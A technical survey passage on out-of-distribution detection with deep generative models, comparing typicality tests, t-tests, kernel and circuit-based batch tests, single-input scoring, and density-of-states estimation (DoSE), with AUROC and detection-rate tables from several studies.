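| Model → OOD data | Typicality | t-test | KS | MMD | KSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow → MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 21% |
| Glow → NotMNIST | 69% | 67% | 61% | 37% | 1% |
| PixelCNN → MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27% | 29% |
| PixelCNN → NotMNIST | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 61% |
| VAE → MNIST | 94% | 93% | 100% | 41% | 17% |
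| VAE → NotMNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The t-test came within two percentage points of the typicality test in every row. On the colour photographs, the largest gap at any batch size was three points. The t-test did much worse only on pairs of MNIST images, where it flagged 23 percent against the typicality test's 56 percent under PixelCNN, and 20 percent against 37 percent under the VAE. Part of that difference comes from the typicality test's looser threshold, which wrongly flagged about 3 percent of in-distribution pairs, compared with about 1 percent for the t-test.

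The close match limits what the experiments prove about typical sets. They show that average log-likelihood is informative in a two-sided test, which a t-test could have shown without the concept of typical sets.

The KS test, which compares whole distributions, did better than the typicality test in some cases. On ImageNet → CIFAR-10 at M = 25, it flagged 89 percent of batches, while the typicality test flagged 74 percent. But the KS test never flagged a pair of images from any OOD data set. The usual large-sample formula for the test would explain this, because it cannot give a p-value below 0.01 for two inputs, however extreme they are. Overlapping likelihoods cannot be the whole reason, because the typicality test flagged every pair on SVHN → ImageNet.

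MMD and KSD detected the NotMNIST batches that PixelCNN's likelihoods could not separate, because they also use information about the images themselves. They did much worse on MNIST, although it looks just as unlike clothing. Even at M = 25, MMD flagged only 59 percent of MNIST batches under PixelCNN. Nalisnick and colleagues did not run either test on the colour photographs because they found that both needed too much computation for a system that must decide as inputs arrive. A fifth alternative, an annulus test in Glow's latent space, gave erratic results.

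### Batch detectors from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods still test a batch but use more than its average log-likelihood. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (August 2026) propose one for probabilistic circuits in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over many variables from simple distributions over single variables. It multiplies distributions over separate groups of variables and takes weighted averages of distributions over the same group. Each node is therefore a model of some of the variables, with its own likelihood.

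The test computes the likelihood of every input at a selected set of nodes and averages each node's values over the batch. It then measures the distance between this list of averages and the list that the circuit predicts for its own samples:

d = ‖μ − μ̂‖

Here μ contains the predicted averages and μ̂ contains the observed ones. For suitable circuits, we can calculate exactly both μ and the covariances that set an approximate threshold, so the method needs no held-out data.

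Bhumika K and colleagues trained circuits on one class from a table of data, such as readings from a healthy motor, and used other classes, such as readings from faulty motors, as OOD data. These are averages over five data sets, with a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent:

| | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, circuit test | 72% | 99% | 100% |
| Detection rate, MMD | 68% | 98% | 100% |
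| Detection rate, typicality test | 35% | 61% | 85% |
| False alarms on real data, circuit test | 7% | 9% | 18% |
| False alarms on real data, MMD | 7% | 17% | 81% |
| False alarms on real data, typicality test | 5% | 9% | 75% |

The typicality test had a false-alarm rate of 75 percent at M = 1,000 because the experiment allowed no held-out data and the test had to take its reference values from samples of the circuit. Real data always differ a little from such samples, and in large batches that constant gap outweighs the random variation. On Connect-4, a data set of board-game positions, the test flagged every in-distribution batch at M = 1,000 and only a third of the OOD ones. The original procedure removes most of this problem by estimating the entropy from training data and the threshold from held-out data.

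For batches of ten or 100 inputs, the typicality test had a similar false-alarm rate to the circuit test, so its lower detection rates are harder to attribute to a difference in false alarms. The size of the detection gap at M = 10 is uncertain, however. When Bhumika K and colleagues compared different sets of nodes, the set they chose for their test detected only 37 percent of batches at M = 10, about as many as the typicality test, but 92 percent at M = 100.

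For single inputs the order was reversed, with 12 percent for the typicality test and 4 percent for the circuit test. Results on handwritten digits also depended on how well the circuit fitted the data. At M = 1,000, the circuit test wrongly flagged 18 percent of in-distribution batches with 7 × 7 pixel images and 82 percent with the full 28 × 28 pixels, where the circuit's own samples looked broken and noisy. Small batches still worked at full resolution. At M = 10, the test detected 99.6 percent of OOD batches and wrongly flagged 7 percent of in-distribution ones.

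The circuit test also gives a clue about what has changed. When the model was trained only on 0s and the batch contained 8s, the nodes with the largest differences covered the centre of the image, where an 8 has a stroke and a 0 has none. This helps an engineer find a faulty sensor, but it does not identify which inputs in a batch are faulty.

Two other methods compare a new batch with stored reference data and do not use likelihoods. English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, blend each reference input with each new input and add noise. If the two sets come from the same distribution, a blend with 25 percent of the new input has the same distribution as a blend with 75 percent, and the test measures how much the two blends' distributions differ. It requires no training. Shuffling inputs between the two sets gives a threshold with an exact false-alarm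 guarantee at any sample size, and the test matches or beats the leading kernel tests.

In *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar symmetry in flow matching. They train a network on half of the data to find differences between the two sets, then test whether those differences persist in the other half. The method is particularly good at telling apart images from different sources. They also point out that the power of MMD depends critically on its kernel and that generic kernels often lose power quickly in high dimensions, which fits MMD's uneven results in 2019. Because both methods examine the inputs themselves, they can in principle detect an out-of-distribution batch even when its likelihoods are ordinary. But the user has to keep reference data, and the network needs enough new inputs to learn from half of them.

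Grosso and colleagues built the SPARKER detector for mixed batches. It fits a few bell-shaped bumps to the regions where the batch has more or fewer points than a reference sample, so it can detect a small cluster that barely changes any average. With five bumps, it flagged 86 percent of the batches with five points near 9 and 92 percent of those with 90 points near 1.6. The typicality test flagged 16 and 3 percent. These comparisons used a classical density estimate instead of a deep generative model.

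Grosso and colleagues also tried SPARKER on text, with batches of 1,000 lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* that contained some imitations by a language model. When 5 percent of the lines were imitations, SPARKER detected almost every batch, at least five times as many as any method they compared it with. It also scores each input. In a batch of photographs that contained some striped textures, a cutoff on this score picked out 92.5 percent of the textures and 1.1 percent of the ordinary photographs. SPARKER is slow because it has to fit its bumps again for every new batch, and they ran it on 300 anomaly-free batches to set the threshold.

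## Testing a single input

Most systems need an answer for each input as it arrives. A clinic that uses a classifier to read electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) cannot wait for 25 patients before deciding whether to trust the first result. Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier that labeled two-second EEG segments as normal or abnormal with 80.5 percent accuracy. When they added a copy of every segment at twice the expected sampling rate, overall accuracy fell to 67.5 percent. That implies about 54.5 percent accuracy on the altered copies, close to guessing.

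Morningstar and colleagues object to the batch test on these grounds and add that it performs noticeably worse as M falls to 1. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025), which scores single images with a diffusion model's approximate likelihood, calls M = 1 the "most difficult scenario".

### From a batch to one input

At M = 1, the test statistic is the typicality score, |−log p(x) − Ĥ|, and calibration is simpler. Bergamin and colleagues skip the bootstrap and use the scores of all the held-out inputs directly. With unlimited resamples, the bootstrap would approach the distribution of these scores. With 5,000 held-out images, the threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate is roughly the 50th largest score.

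Testing a single input loses the benefit of averaging over several. Bergamin and colleagues measured this loss by scoring MNIST digits singly and in pairs with five models trained on FashionMNIST. The models include PixelCNN++, which is an improved PixelCNN, and a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of hidden variables. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and Adam and RMSProp are two algorithms for adjusting a network's weights.

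| Model | AUROC, one image | AUROC, two images |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ with dropout | 0.831 | 0.951 |
| PixelCNN++ without dropout | 0.758 | 0.908 |
| Glow trained with Adam | 0.699 | 0.853 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.488 | 0.663 |
| Glow trained with RMSProp | 0.481 | 0.619 |

Averaging also makes a skewed distribution more symmetric, so skew matters more for single inputs. Even the 100-dimensional Gaussian is slightly skewed. With its single-input threshold of 18.4 nats on both sides, about 85 percent of the false alarms come from inputs with unusually low likelihoods. A user who wants equal false-alarm rates on both sides can set two separate limits, each cutting off 0.5 percent of the held-out inputs. For this Gaussian, the limits are about 16.3 nats below the entropy and 20.1 nats above it. Wang and colleagues make a smaller adjustment in their two-sided test by measuring distance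 from the median log-likelihood instead of the mean.

### Bias and variance

Morningstar and colleagues derived a bound that helps to explain why single inputs are hard. It limits how often in-distribution data fall outside the margin ε. As before, p* is the true distribution and p is the model. For M independent draws from p*, let

Y = (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H(p*)

The derivation takes four steps:

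1. Whenever the data fall outside the margin, Y² is greater than ε². The average of Y² is therefore at least ε² times the probability of falling outside (Markov's inequality).
2. The average of Y² equals the square of Y's average plus the variance of Y.
3. The average of Y is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p*, which is KL(p* ‖ p).
4. Because the draws are independent, the variance of Y is Var[log p(x)] / M.

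Putting these together gives

P(|Y| > ε) · ε² ≤ KL(p* ‖ p)² + Var[log p(x)] / M

The KL term is a bias that a larger batch does not reduce, because a model that fits poorly shifts every average away from H(p*). The variance term measures how much −log p varies across in-distribution inputs. Averaging over a batch of 100 divides this term by 100, but testing a single input does not reduce it.

Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average of −log p over the training data. That average estimates H(p*) + KL, and H(p*) is fixed by the data, so training reduces the KL term. The objective does not reward a model for giving its training inputs similar likelihoods. Morningstar and colleagues conclude that a model chosen only for its low KL will generally have a looser bound for a single input (M = 1).

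In practice, the variance matters more than the bound suggests. The usual test measures distance from Ĥ, which already includes the KL divergence, so the bias largely cancels, leaving mainly the variance. A better model cannot remove all of this variance, because some data sets contain both very predictable and very unpredictable images. Bomatter and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 as one such data set. When they pooled its test images with SVHN's, the images with the highest and the lowest likelihoods came from CIFAR-10.

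However, low variance alone does not make a good detector. A model that gives every image the same probability has zero variance, but its typicality score is the same for every input, so it detects nothing. Such a model can be identified by its KL term, because its KL divergence from real photographs is very large.

The bound is also too loose for setting thresholds. For the 100-dimensional Gaussian and a perfect model, KL is zero and the variance is 50, so guaranteeing at most 1 percent false alarms requires a margin of √(50/0.01), or about 71 nats. The origin is 50 nats from the entropy, so it would pass, although the true threshold of 18.4 nats would reject it.

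### Whether equipartition applies to one image

The equipartition property can apply to a single image only if the image's dimensions are treated as the sequence. Nalisnick and colleagues note that this requires the likelihood to factorise, so that log p(x) is a sum of separate terms log p(xⱼ).

Image models do not factorise in this way. PixelCNN's log-likelihood is a sum over pixels, but each term depends on the earlier pixels, and the terms tend to rise and fall together. In a picture of a plane against a clear sky, for example, thousands of sky pixels are all easy to predict. Besides the log-concave family, Wang and colleagues know of concentration results only for stationary ergodic processes, which are sequences whose statistics stay the same along their whole length and whose long-run averages converge. Photographs do not fit that description well either, since the top of a picture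 often differs systematically from the bottom.

Real image likelihoods appear to be much more spread out than factorisation would imply. For Glow, the gap of about 3,300 bits between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is about 1.7 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 1,900 bits. For a standard Gaussian with the same 3,072 dimensions, it would be 57 bits. If CIFAR-10 likelihoods were that concentrated, the gap would be nearly 60 standard deviations and the test would almost never miss an SVHN image.

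Without concentration, the entropy may not be a typical value. Suppose half of a data set consists of plain images with −log p near 100 nats and the other half of busy images near 200. The entropy is about 150 nats, and a batch of 100 images will average close to that, but no single image is near it. Every in-distribution image therefore gets a typicality score of about 50, while an OOD image at 150 nats gets zero, the best possible score. Density-of-states estimation avoids this problem because it scores an image by how common its value is rather than by how far that value lies from the average.

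The single-input test does not need equipartition to keep its false-alarm rate, which is set using held-out data whatever the shape of the distribution. But without equipartition, there is no theoretical reason to expect a high detection rate. Wang and colleagues therefore include the two-sided test as a natural baseline that has no concentration guarantee.

### The price of testing both sides

A two-sided test checks for shifts in both directions, so it is less powerful than a one-sided test in the direction of the actual shift. The loss of power is easy to calculate when −log p is normally distributed with the same variance for in-distribution and OOD inputs. Let X and Y be the values of −log p for a random in-distribution input and a random OOD input, both measured in standard deviations from the in-distribution mean, and let δ be the mean of Y.

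If the OOD likelihoods are lower, the one-sided AUROC is the chance that Y exceeds X. Call this chance a. Since Y − X has mean δ and variance 2, a = Φ(δ/√2). The two-sided AUROC is the chance that |Y| exceeds |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. With equal variances, these two quantities are independent and each is positive with probability a. Both are therefore positive with probability a² and both negative with probability (1 − a)², so

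two-sided AUROC = a² + (1 − a)²

The formula gives the same result when the OOD likelihoods are higher, if a is the AUROC of a rule that flags high likelihoods. The table also lists detection rates at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Shift δ | One-sided AUROC, right direction | One-sided AUROC, wrong direction | Two-sided AUROC | One-sided detection, right direction | Two-sided detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
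| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 9% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 75% | 66% |

The formula predicts real results quite well. The table below compares its predictions with two results that Morningstar and colleagues obtained with Glow and four that Bomatter and Gouk obtained by altering EEG segments. Of these alterations, low-pass filtering removes fast activity and leaves a smoother signal, while re-referencing changes the electrode against which the others are measured.

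| Test | AUROC, flagging low likelihoods | Two-sided AUROC, predicted | Two-sided AUROC, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.848 |
| EEG, low-pass filter at 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| EEG, doubled sampling rate | 0.143 | 0.755 | 0.816 |
| EEG, all channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.709 | 0.726 |
| EEG, re-referenced to one electrode | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.937 |

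Bomatter and Gouk tested 15 such alterations, and the formula comes within 0.07 of the observed figure for all of them.

With the same Glow models, testing both sides does slightly worse on CelebA and much better on SVHN than testing one side. The EEG results are stronger evidence for testing both sides, because the likelihood can shift in either direction within one application. Smoothing a recording raises its likelihood, and shuffling its channels lowers it. A hospital has no reason to expect a wrong filter setting more than a misplugged electrode, so it cannot choose in advance which side to test.

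A two-sided test does not help when the fault is mild. Swapping two of the 19 EEG channels gives a two-sided AUROC of 0.521, and lowering the filter's cutoff from 50 to 45 Hz gives 0.507.

### When the spreads differ

The formula fails when OOD likelihoods are much more or less spread out than in-distribution ones. If both groups are normal with the same mean and the OOD standard deviation is r times the in-distribution one, the two-sided AUROC is (2/π) arctan r. It is 0.5 for equal spreads, 0.70 if the OOD spread is twice as wide, and 0.30 if it is half as wide.

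The two-sided test can do worse than guessing when the out-of-distribution likelihoods have a narrower spread than the in-distribution ones. Bomatter and colleagues point out that, for CIFAR-10 → CelebA, the likelihoods overlap heavily and CelebA's are more concentrated. Their flow-matching model has a one-sided AUROC of 0.496 on this pair and a two-sided AUROC of 0.421, so the two-sided test tends to score the faces as more typical of CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10's own images. Under the arctan formula, a CelebA spread about a fifth narrower than CIFAR-10's would be enough to explain the two-sided AUROC.

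A wide OOD spread has the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CelebA and tested it on CIFAR-10, testing both sides did not lower the AUROC, which was 0.84 for the two-sided test and 0.82 for the one-sided test.

### Results across models and experiments

Three groups scored single images by typicality alone between 2020 and 2022. Their figures for CIFAR-10 → SVHN agree closely once the kind of model is taken into account:

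| Experiment | Model | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | 0.064 | 0.870 |
| Bergamin and colleagues | Glow trained with Adam | 0.063 | 0.862 |
| Bergamin and colleagues | Hierarchical VAE | 0.064 | 0.868 |
| Wang and colleagues | VAE with 512 hidden variables | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Bergamin and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.155 | 0.646 |

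The 2026 flow-matching figure of 0.790 falls between the two clusters, so newer models have not made the score more powerful on this pairing.

Results on FashionMNIST → MNIST are much less stable. The five models that Bergamin and colleagues tested range from 0.48 to 0.83, and how well the models fit the data doesn't explain the gap between best and worst in any simple way. The two Glows have nearly identical average likelihoods (3.02 and 3.04 bits per dimension), yet one scores 0.699 and the other 0.481. We would expect this from the bound, since likelihoods with the same average can have different spreads. For the hierarchical VAE, the main results give 0.488 but an appendix gives 0.834. Five retrained copies averaged 0.506, which supports the lower figure.

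Even the direction of the shift depends on the model. A simpler VAE trained by Morningstar and colleagues gave MNIST digits lower likelihoods than clothing, while the hierarchical VAE gave them higher likelihoods. The simpler VAE had an AUROC of 0.931 with a one-sided test and 0.901 with a two-sided test. Probabilistic PCA, a much cruder model that fits a Gaussian with a limited number of main directions, also gave the digits low likelihoods. Its two-sided AUROC was 0.959, better than any of the five deep models.

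Results on CIFAR-10 → CelebA depend heavily on how researchers shrink the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. Bergamin and colleagues compared three standard methods using the same Glow model. The two-sided test's AUROC was 0.391 with bilinear interpolation, 0.618 with Lanczos and 0.883 with nearest-neighbour, which leaves the sharpest edges. They noticed that the one-sided results of Morningstar and colleagues resemble those for nearest-neighbour, while several other papers' results resemble those for bilinear. The one-sided rule did better than the two-sided test under all three methods, so the choice of method does not explain the two-sided test's disadvantage, but much of what either rule detects here may be the resizing rather than the faces.

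The score cannot reliably detect some OOD inputs, whichever of these models is used. On CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, Morningstar and colleagues obtained 0.548 and Bergamin and colleagues between 0.545 and 0.551. Wang and colleagues removed the CIFAR-100 classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10, which should have made the task easier, and still got only 0.55 to 0.59. Turning CIFAR-10 images upside down gave 0.501.

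Results for ordinary image damage fall in between. Bomatter and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 test images and found an average AUROC of 0.59 with the one-sided rule and 0.69 with the two-sided rule. The two-sided rule raised the AUROC from 0.19 to 0.69 for reduced contrast and from 0.20 to 0.68 for Gaussian blur. For frost, which lowers the likelihood, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.71. Both rules detected Gaussian noise perfectly.

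Whether the typicality score ranks above the one-sided rule overall depends on the mix of tests. Across their pairings, Morningstar and colleagues found an average rank of 2.7 for the typicality score and 2.2 for the one-sided rule (lower is better), although they considered the typicality score more reliable. Many of those pairings were easy, and the one-sided rule scored close to 1 on them. Wang and colleagues used six pairings for PixelCNN++ and similar models. The one-sided rule scored below 0.5 on four of them, and the two-sided test had the better average rank, 2.5 against 3.67.

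### Good rankings with few detections

Researchers disagree about how well this test works on single inputs. Bergamin and colleagues write that it works well and that their experiments confirm this. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet applied typicality successfully to single inputs from general distributions. Both views are defensible, because a test with an AUROC of 0.86 ranks inputs fairly well but can still miss most OOD inputs when few false alarms are allowed. In the normal model, this AUROC corresponds to a shift of two standard deviations, at which the test misses 72 percent of OOD inputs at a 1 percent false alarm rate.

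AUROC can even rise while the detection rate falls. If the shift stays at two standard deviations but the spread of the OOD inputs is halved, they form a tight group farther from the entropy than most in-distribution inputs, so the AUROC rises from 0.86 to 0.93. But fewer of them reach the threshold at 2.58 standard deviations, so the detection rate drops from 28 to 12 percent.

Something similar seems to happen with SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues pooled the test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN and displayed the 150 with the highest typicality scores. Most were CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds, even though the AUROC was 0.790. SVHN supplies 26,032 of the 36,032 test images, so a random 150 would include about 108 SVHN images. If more than half of the 150 displayed came from CIFAR-10, a threshold that flagged only those 150 would wrongly flag at least 0.75 percent of the CIFAR-10 images and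 detect less than 0.3 percent of the SVHN images. Morningstar and colleagues saw a related pattern with Glow, whose false alarms were a mix of images with uniform backgrounds and images with noisy ones.

This matters most when a reviewer can check only a few inputs. A reviewer who looked at those 150 images would have found fewer house numbers than by choosing at random. The score is more useful as a low-compute filter against extreme inputs, such as the random noise that Morningstar and colleagues detected with an AUROC of 1.000, or when a false-alarm rate of 10 or 20 percent is acceptable. With a shift of two standard deviations, allowing 10 percent false alarms raises the detection rate from 28 to 64 percent.

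## Scoring several statistics together with density-of-states estimation

The typicality score uses only the log-likelihood, so it cannot detect OOD inputs whose log-likelihoods are similar to those of in-distribution data. Nalisnick and colleagues found an example when they trained Glow on CelebA, which contains photographs of faces, and tested it on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles. The log-likelihood histograms of the two data sets peak at nearly the same value, and the average for the CIFAR-10 test set was even closer to the training average than the average for the CelebA test set was. A larger batch would therefore not help, because any threshold that rejects CIFAR-10 would also reject new faces.

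Nalisnick and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limitation of deep generative models' likelihoods, but Morningstar and colleagues attributed much of it to the test. A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, and CIFAR-10 images can be distinguished from the faces when the two terms are plotted separately. Morningstar and colleagues' method, density-of-states estimation (DoSE), scores several such summary statistics and flags inputs whose values are rare among training data.

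### Two shifts that cancel

The latent term, log p(z), measures how probable the flow's output vector z is under its simple starting distribution. The Jacobian term, log |det ∂z/∂x|, measures how much the flow stretches space around the image x. In this invented example, the two terms vary independently among training images:

| | Latent term | Jacobian term | log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training average | −140 | 40 | −100 |
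| Training standard deviation | 5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| New in-distribution image | −143 | 42 | −101 |
| OOD image | −160 | 60 | −100 |

The OOD image has a typicality score of 0, which is better than the in-distribution image's score of 1. But each of the OOD image's terms is four standard deviations from the average. If the terms are normally distributed, only about one training image in 16,000 has a latent term that extreme.

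On a plot with one term on each axis, images with equal likelihood lie on a diagonal line, because a rise in one term offsets an equal fall in the other. The one-sided rule rejects every image on one side of such a line. The typicality test accepts every image within a diagonal band, no matter where along the band it lies. Morningstar and colleagues drew this plot for a Glow trained on CelebA and found that the CIFAR-10 images fell mostly inside the band but away from the CelebA images. The typicality score had an AUROC of about 0.63 on this pairing, while the two versions of DoSE reached about 0.86 and 0.95.

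### The density of states

The name comes from statistical physics, where a state is one complete arrangement of a system's particles. The density of states counts how many arrangements share a given value of a property such as energy. The chance of observing a particular energy depends on how many arrangements have that energy and how probable each one is. For the same reason, 100 tosses of the biased coin often give ten tails and almost never all heads.

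Physicists can often calculate this density from first principles. No such calculation exists for photographs, so DoSE estimates from training data how often a statistic takes each value. Applying this to the log-likelihood gives a more flexible typicality test, which can flag values that are too low, too high, or in a gap between two groups of common values.

Other statistics can reveal other differences. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, a test on the first coordinate would never flag the origin, because 0 is the most common value for that coordinate. A test on the largest coordinate would flag it, because the largest coordinate of a random draw averages about 2.5 and has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being 0 or less.

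### The procedure

DoSE works with a model that is already trained, provided some in-distribution data were held out. Morningstar and colleagues held out 10 percent of the training set.

1. Choose the summary statistics and compute them for every training input.
2. Fit a density to the values of each statistic.
3. Score an input by looking up the density at each of its values and adding the logarithms. A low total means that the input is unusual.
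4. Compare the scores of training and held-out inputs to check for memorisation.
5. Choose a false-alarm rate and set the threshold from the held-out scores.

The first version of DoSE uses a kernel density estimate (KDE), which places a small bell curve on each training value and averages the curves. For training values t₁, …, tₙ, the density at a new value t is

q(t) = (1/nh) Σ φ((t − tᵢ)/h)

where φ is the standard normal density and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the curves. The DoSE score is the sum of log q over all the statistics. One equation in the paper's appendix adds the densities without taking logarithms, but the written procedure uses logarithms. The difference matters, because with plain densities one ordinary statistic could hide another whose value is almost impossible.

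Bergamin and colleagues point out that the bandwidth is an extra setting to choose. Morningstar and colleagues used the default in the SciPy software library, which gives a bandwidth of about 0.16 standard deviations for 10,000 training inputs. With curves this narrow, the density falls steeply outside the range of the training data. A value two standard deviations beyond the most extreme training value loses about 80 nats of log-density, which can outweigh every other statistic. A wider bandwidth would penalise the same value less.

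The second version uses the statistics jointly. It first whitens them, rotating and rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then fits a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around most of the training points.

The memorisation check is needed because the densities describe training inputs. If the model fits those inputs too closely, new in-distribution inputs will look rare. Morningstar and colleagues measured the mismatch between training and held-out scores with the expected calibration error, which was high for both kinds of model until they changed the training. For Glow, they added a penalty on large weights. For the VAE, they initially gave extra weight to keeping the hidden variables close to their prior distribution, then halved that weight every three passes through the data. The error then fell to about 1 percent for most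 models.

A user who cannot retrain the model can fit the densities to held-out data instead. Bomatter and colleagues tried this with flow matching and found little difference. The AUROC rose from 0.802 to 0.812 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN and fell from 0.432 to 0.429 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA.

### Statistics for VAEs and flows

A VAE offers many statistics because it has several parts. Its encoder turns an image x into a distribution q(z|x) over hidden variables, known as the posterior. Its decoder assigns x a probability p(x|z) given those variables, and its prior r(z) describes which hidden variables are common overall. Morningstar and colleagues used five statistics:

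- The cross-entropy is the average of −log r(z) over draws from the posterior. It is high when the encoder produces hidden variables that are rare under the prior.
- The posterior entropy is the average of −log q(z|x). It measures how uncertain the encoder is about the hidden variables.
- The rate is the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, which equals the cross-entropy minus the posterior entropy.
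- The distortion is the average of log p(x|z), which shows how well the decoder can reconstruct the image.
- The importance-weighted estimate is the logarithm of the average of p(x|z) r(z) / q(z|x). It approximates log p(x), the only quantity that the typicality score uses.

Each average used 16 random draws, with the random seed derived from the image so that scoring the same image twice gives the same result. For the VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the log-likelihoods of several OOD data sets overlapped strongly with those of the clothing images, but the rate separated them much better.

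Glow has no encoder distribution or separate decoder, so it offers fewer statistics to choose from. With Glow, DoSE uses log p(x), the latent term and the Jacobian term. Computing log p(x) already requires the other two, so DoSE adds almost nothing to the running time.

### What adding log-densities assumes

The sum of the log-densities is the logarithm of the joint density only if the statistics are independent. These statistics are dependent, because Glow's log p(x) is the sum of its other two statistics and the VAE's rate is the difference between two of its other statistics.

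One consequence is double counting. Let a and b be the distances of the latent and Jacobian terms from their averages, in standard deviations. If all the densities are normal, as in the invented example, an image's score falls below the maximum by

½ [a² + b² + (a + b)²/2]

The last part comes from log p(x). If both terms are two standard deviations too high, the score drops by 8 nats. If one is two standard deviations too high and the other is two too low, the score drops by only 4. Including log p(x) therefore makes DoSE less sensitive to cancelling shifts, relative to other shifts, than it would be with the two terms alone. DoSE still flags the OOD image in the example, which loses 16 nats, because only 1 percent of in-distribution images lose more than about 7.4.

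Treating statistics as independent can also miss an OOD input that breaks the usual relationship between them. Suppose two normally distributed statistics have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input with both values two standard deviations high is fairly ordinary. An input with one value two standard deviations high and the other two low is almost nine standard deviations out along the direction in which training data barely vary. Adding the two log-densities gives both inputs the same score, but whitening makes the second stand out. This may partly explain why the SVM did better than the KDE on CelebA → CIFAR-10.

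Whitening can magnify rounding error when statistics are exactly redundant. For example, if one statistic is the sum of two others, the data vary along one direction only through rounding error, which rescaling can enlarge. Removing one of the three statistics before whitening avoids this and loses no information.

Dependence between the statistics weakens the ranking, but it doesn't necessarily change the false-alarm rate, because the threshold comes from held-out values of the combined score. Bomatter and colleagues tested this kind of calibration on a different combined score, which they deliberately built from two strongly dependent statistics, and the false-alarm rate stayed close to its target.

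DoSE also ignores whether a statistic is unusually high or unusually low, because it scores inputs by density and so flags any rare value. This is appropriate for a log-likelihood but discards useful information when a statistic only rises on OOD inputs. Bergamin and colleagues make this objection, and Bomatter and colleagues have evidence for it from their own detector, which uses two statistics that indicate OOD inputs only when high. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, converting each value to its rank among held-out values and taking the higher rank gave an AUROC of 0.946, while adding KDE log-densities gave 0.915. The ranking method requires knowing which direction each statistic moves on OOD inputs, so it does not transfer directly to DoSE's own statistics.

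### Results with Glow and a VAE

Morningstar and colleagues compared DoSE with the one-sided rule, the typicality score and two other methods. WAIC, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, takes the average log-likelihood under five separately trained models and subtracts the variance between them, on the theory that models disagree about OOD inputs. The likelihood-ratio method subtracts the log-likelihood under a second model, trained on randomly altered images, in order to cancel the contribution of the background. These are AUROCs for single images. The FashionMNIST model is a VAE and the others are Glows:

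| Pairing | One-sided | WAIC | Likelihood ratio | Typicality | DoSE, KDE | DoSE, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.931 | 0.950 | 0.503 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.143 | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 → ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.870 | 0.795 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
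| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 → mirrored CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 → upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |

DoSE improves most on the typicality score where that score was mediocre. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the KDE version reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 13 percent to under 3 percent. On SVHN → CIFAR-10, where typicality did worse than the one-sided rule, it avoids most of the loss in performance from testing both sides. On CIFAR-10 → CelebA, it beats both typicality and the one-sided rule. Across all the pairings tested, both versions of DoSE had an average rank of 1.2, against 2.2 for the one-sided rule, 3.06 for WAIC and 4.19 for likelihood ratios.

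DoSE barely helps with CIFAR-100. Its results on mirrored images are also close to chance, but that is hardly a failure, because a mirrored photograph of a horse is still a plausible photograph. Upside-down images are a fairer test, and DoSE nearly fails it. With a VAE trained on MNIST, the KDE version scored only 0.760 on mirrored digits, while the one-sided rule scored 0.839, so combining several statistics can work less well than using one good one.

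The comparison with likelihood ratios is weak evidence against that method. For every CIFAR-10 pairing in the table, the method's AUROC is within 0.001 of the one-sided rule's, which suggests that subtracting the second model's log-likelihood had almost no effect. Morningstar and colleagues suspect the method would work better with an autoregressive model.

### The same statistics under flow matching

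Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with flow-matching models. They kept the three Glow statistics, replacing the Jacobian term with its continuous counterpart, and used the KDE version:

| Pairing | One-sided | Typicality | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 |
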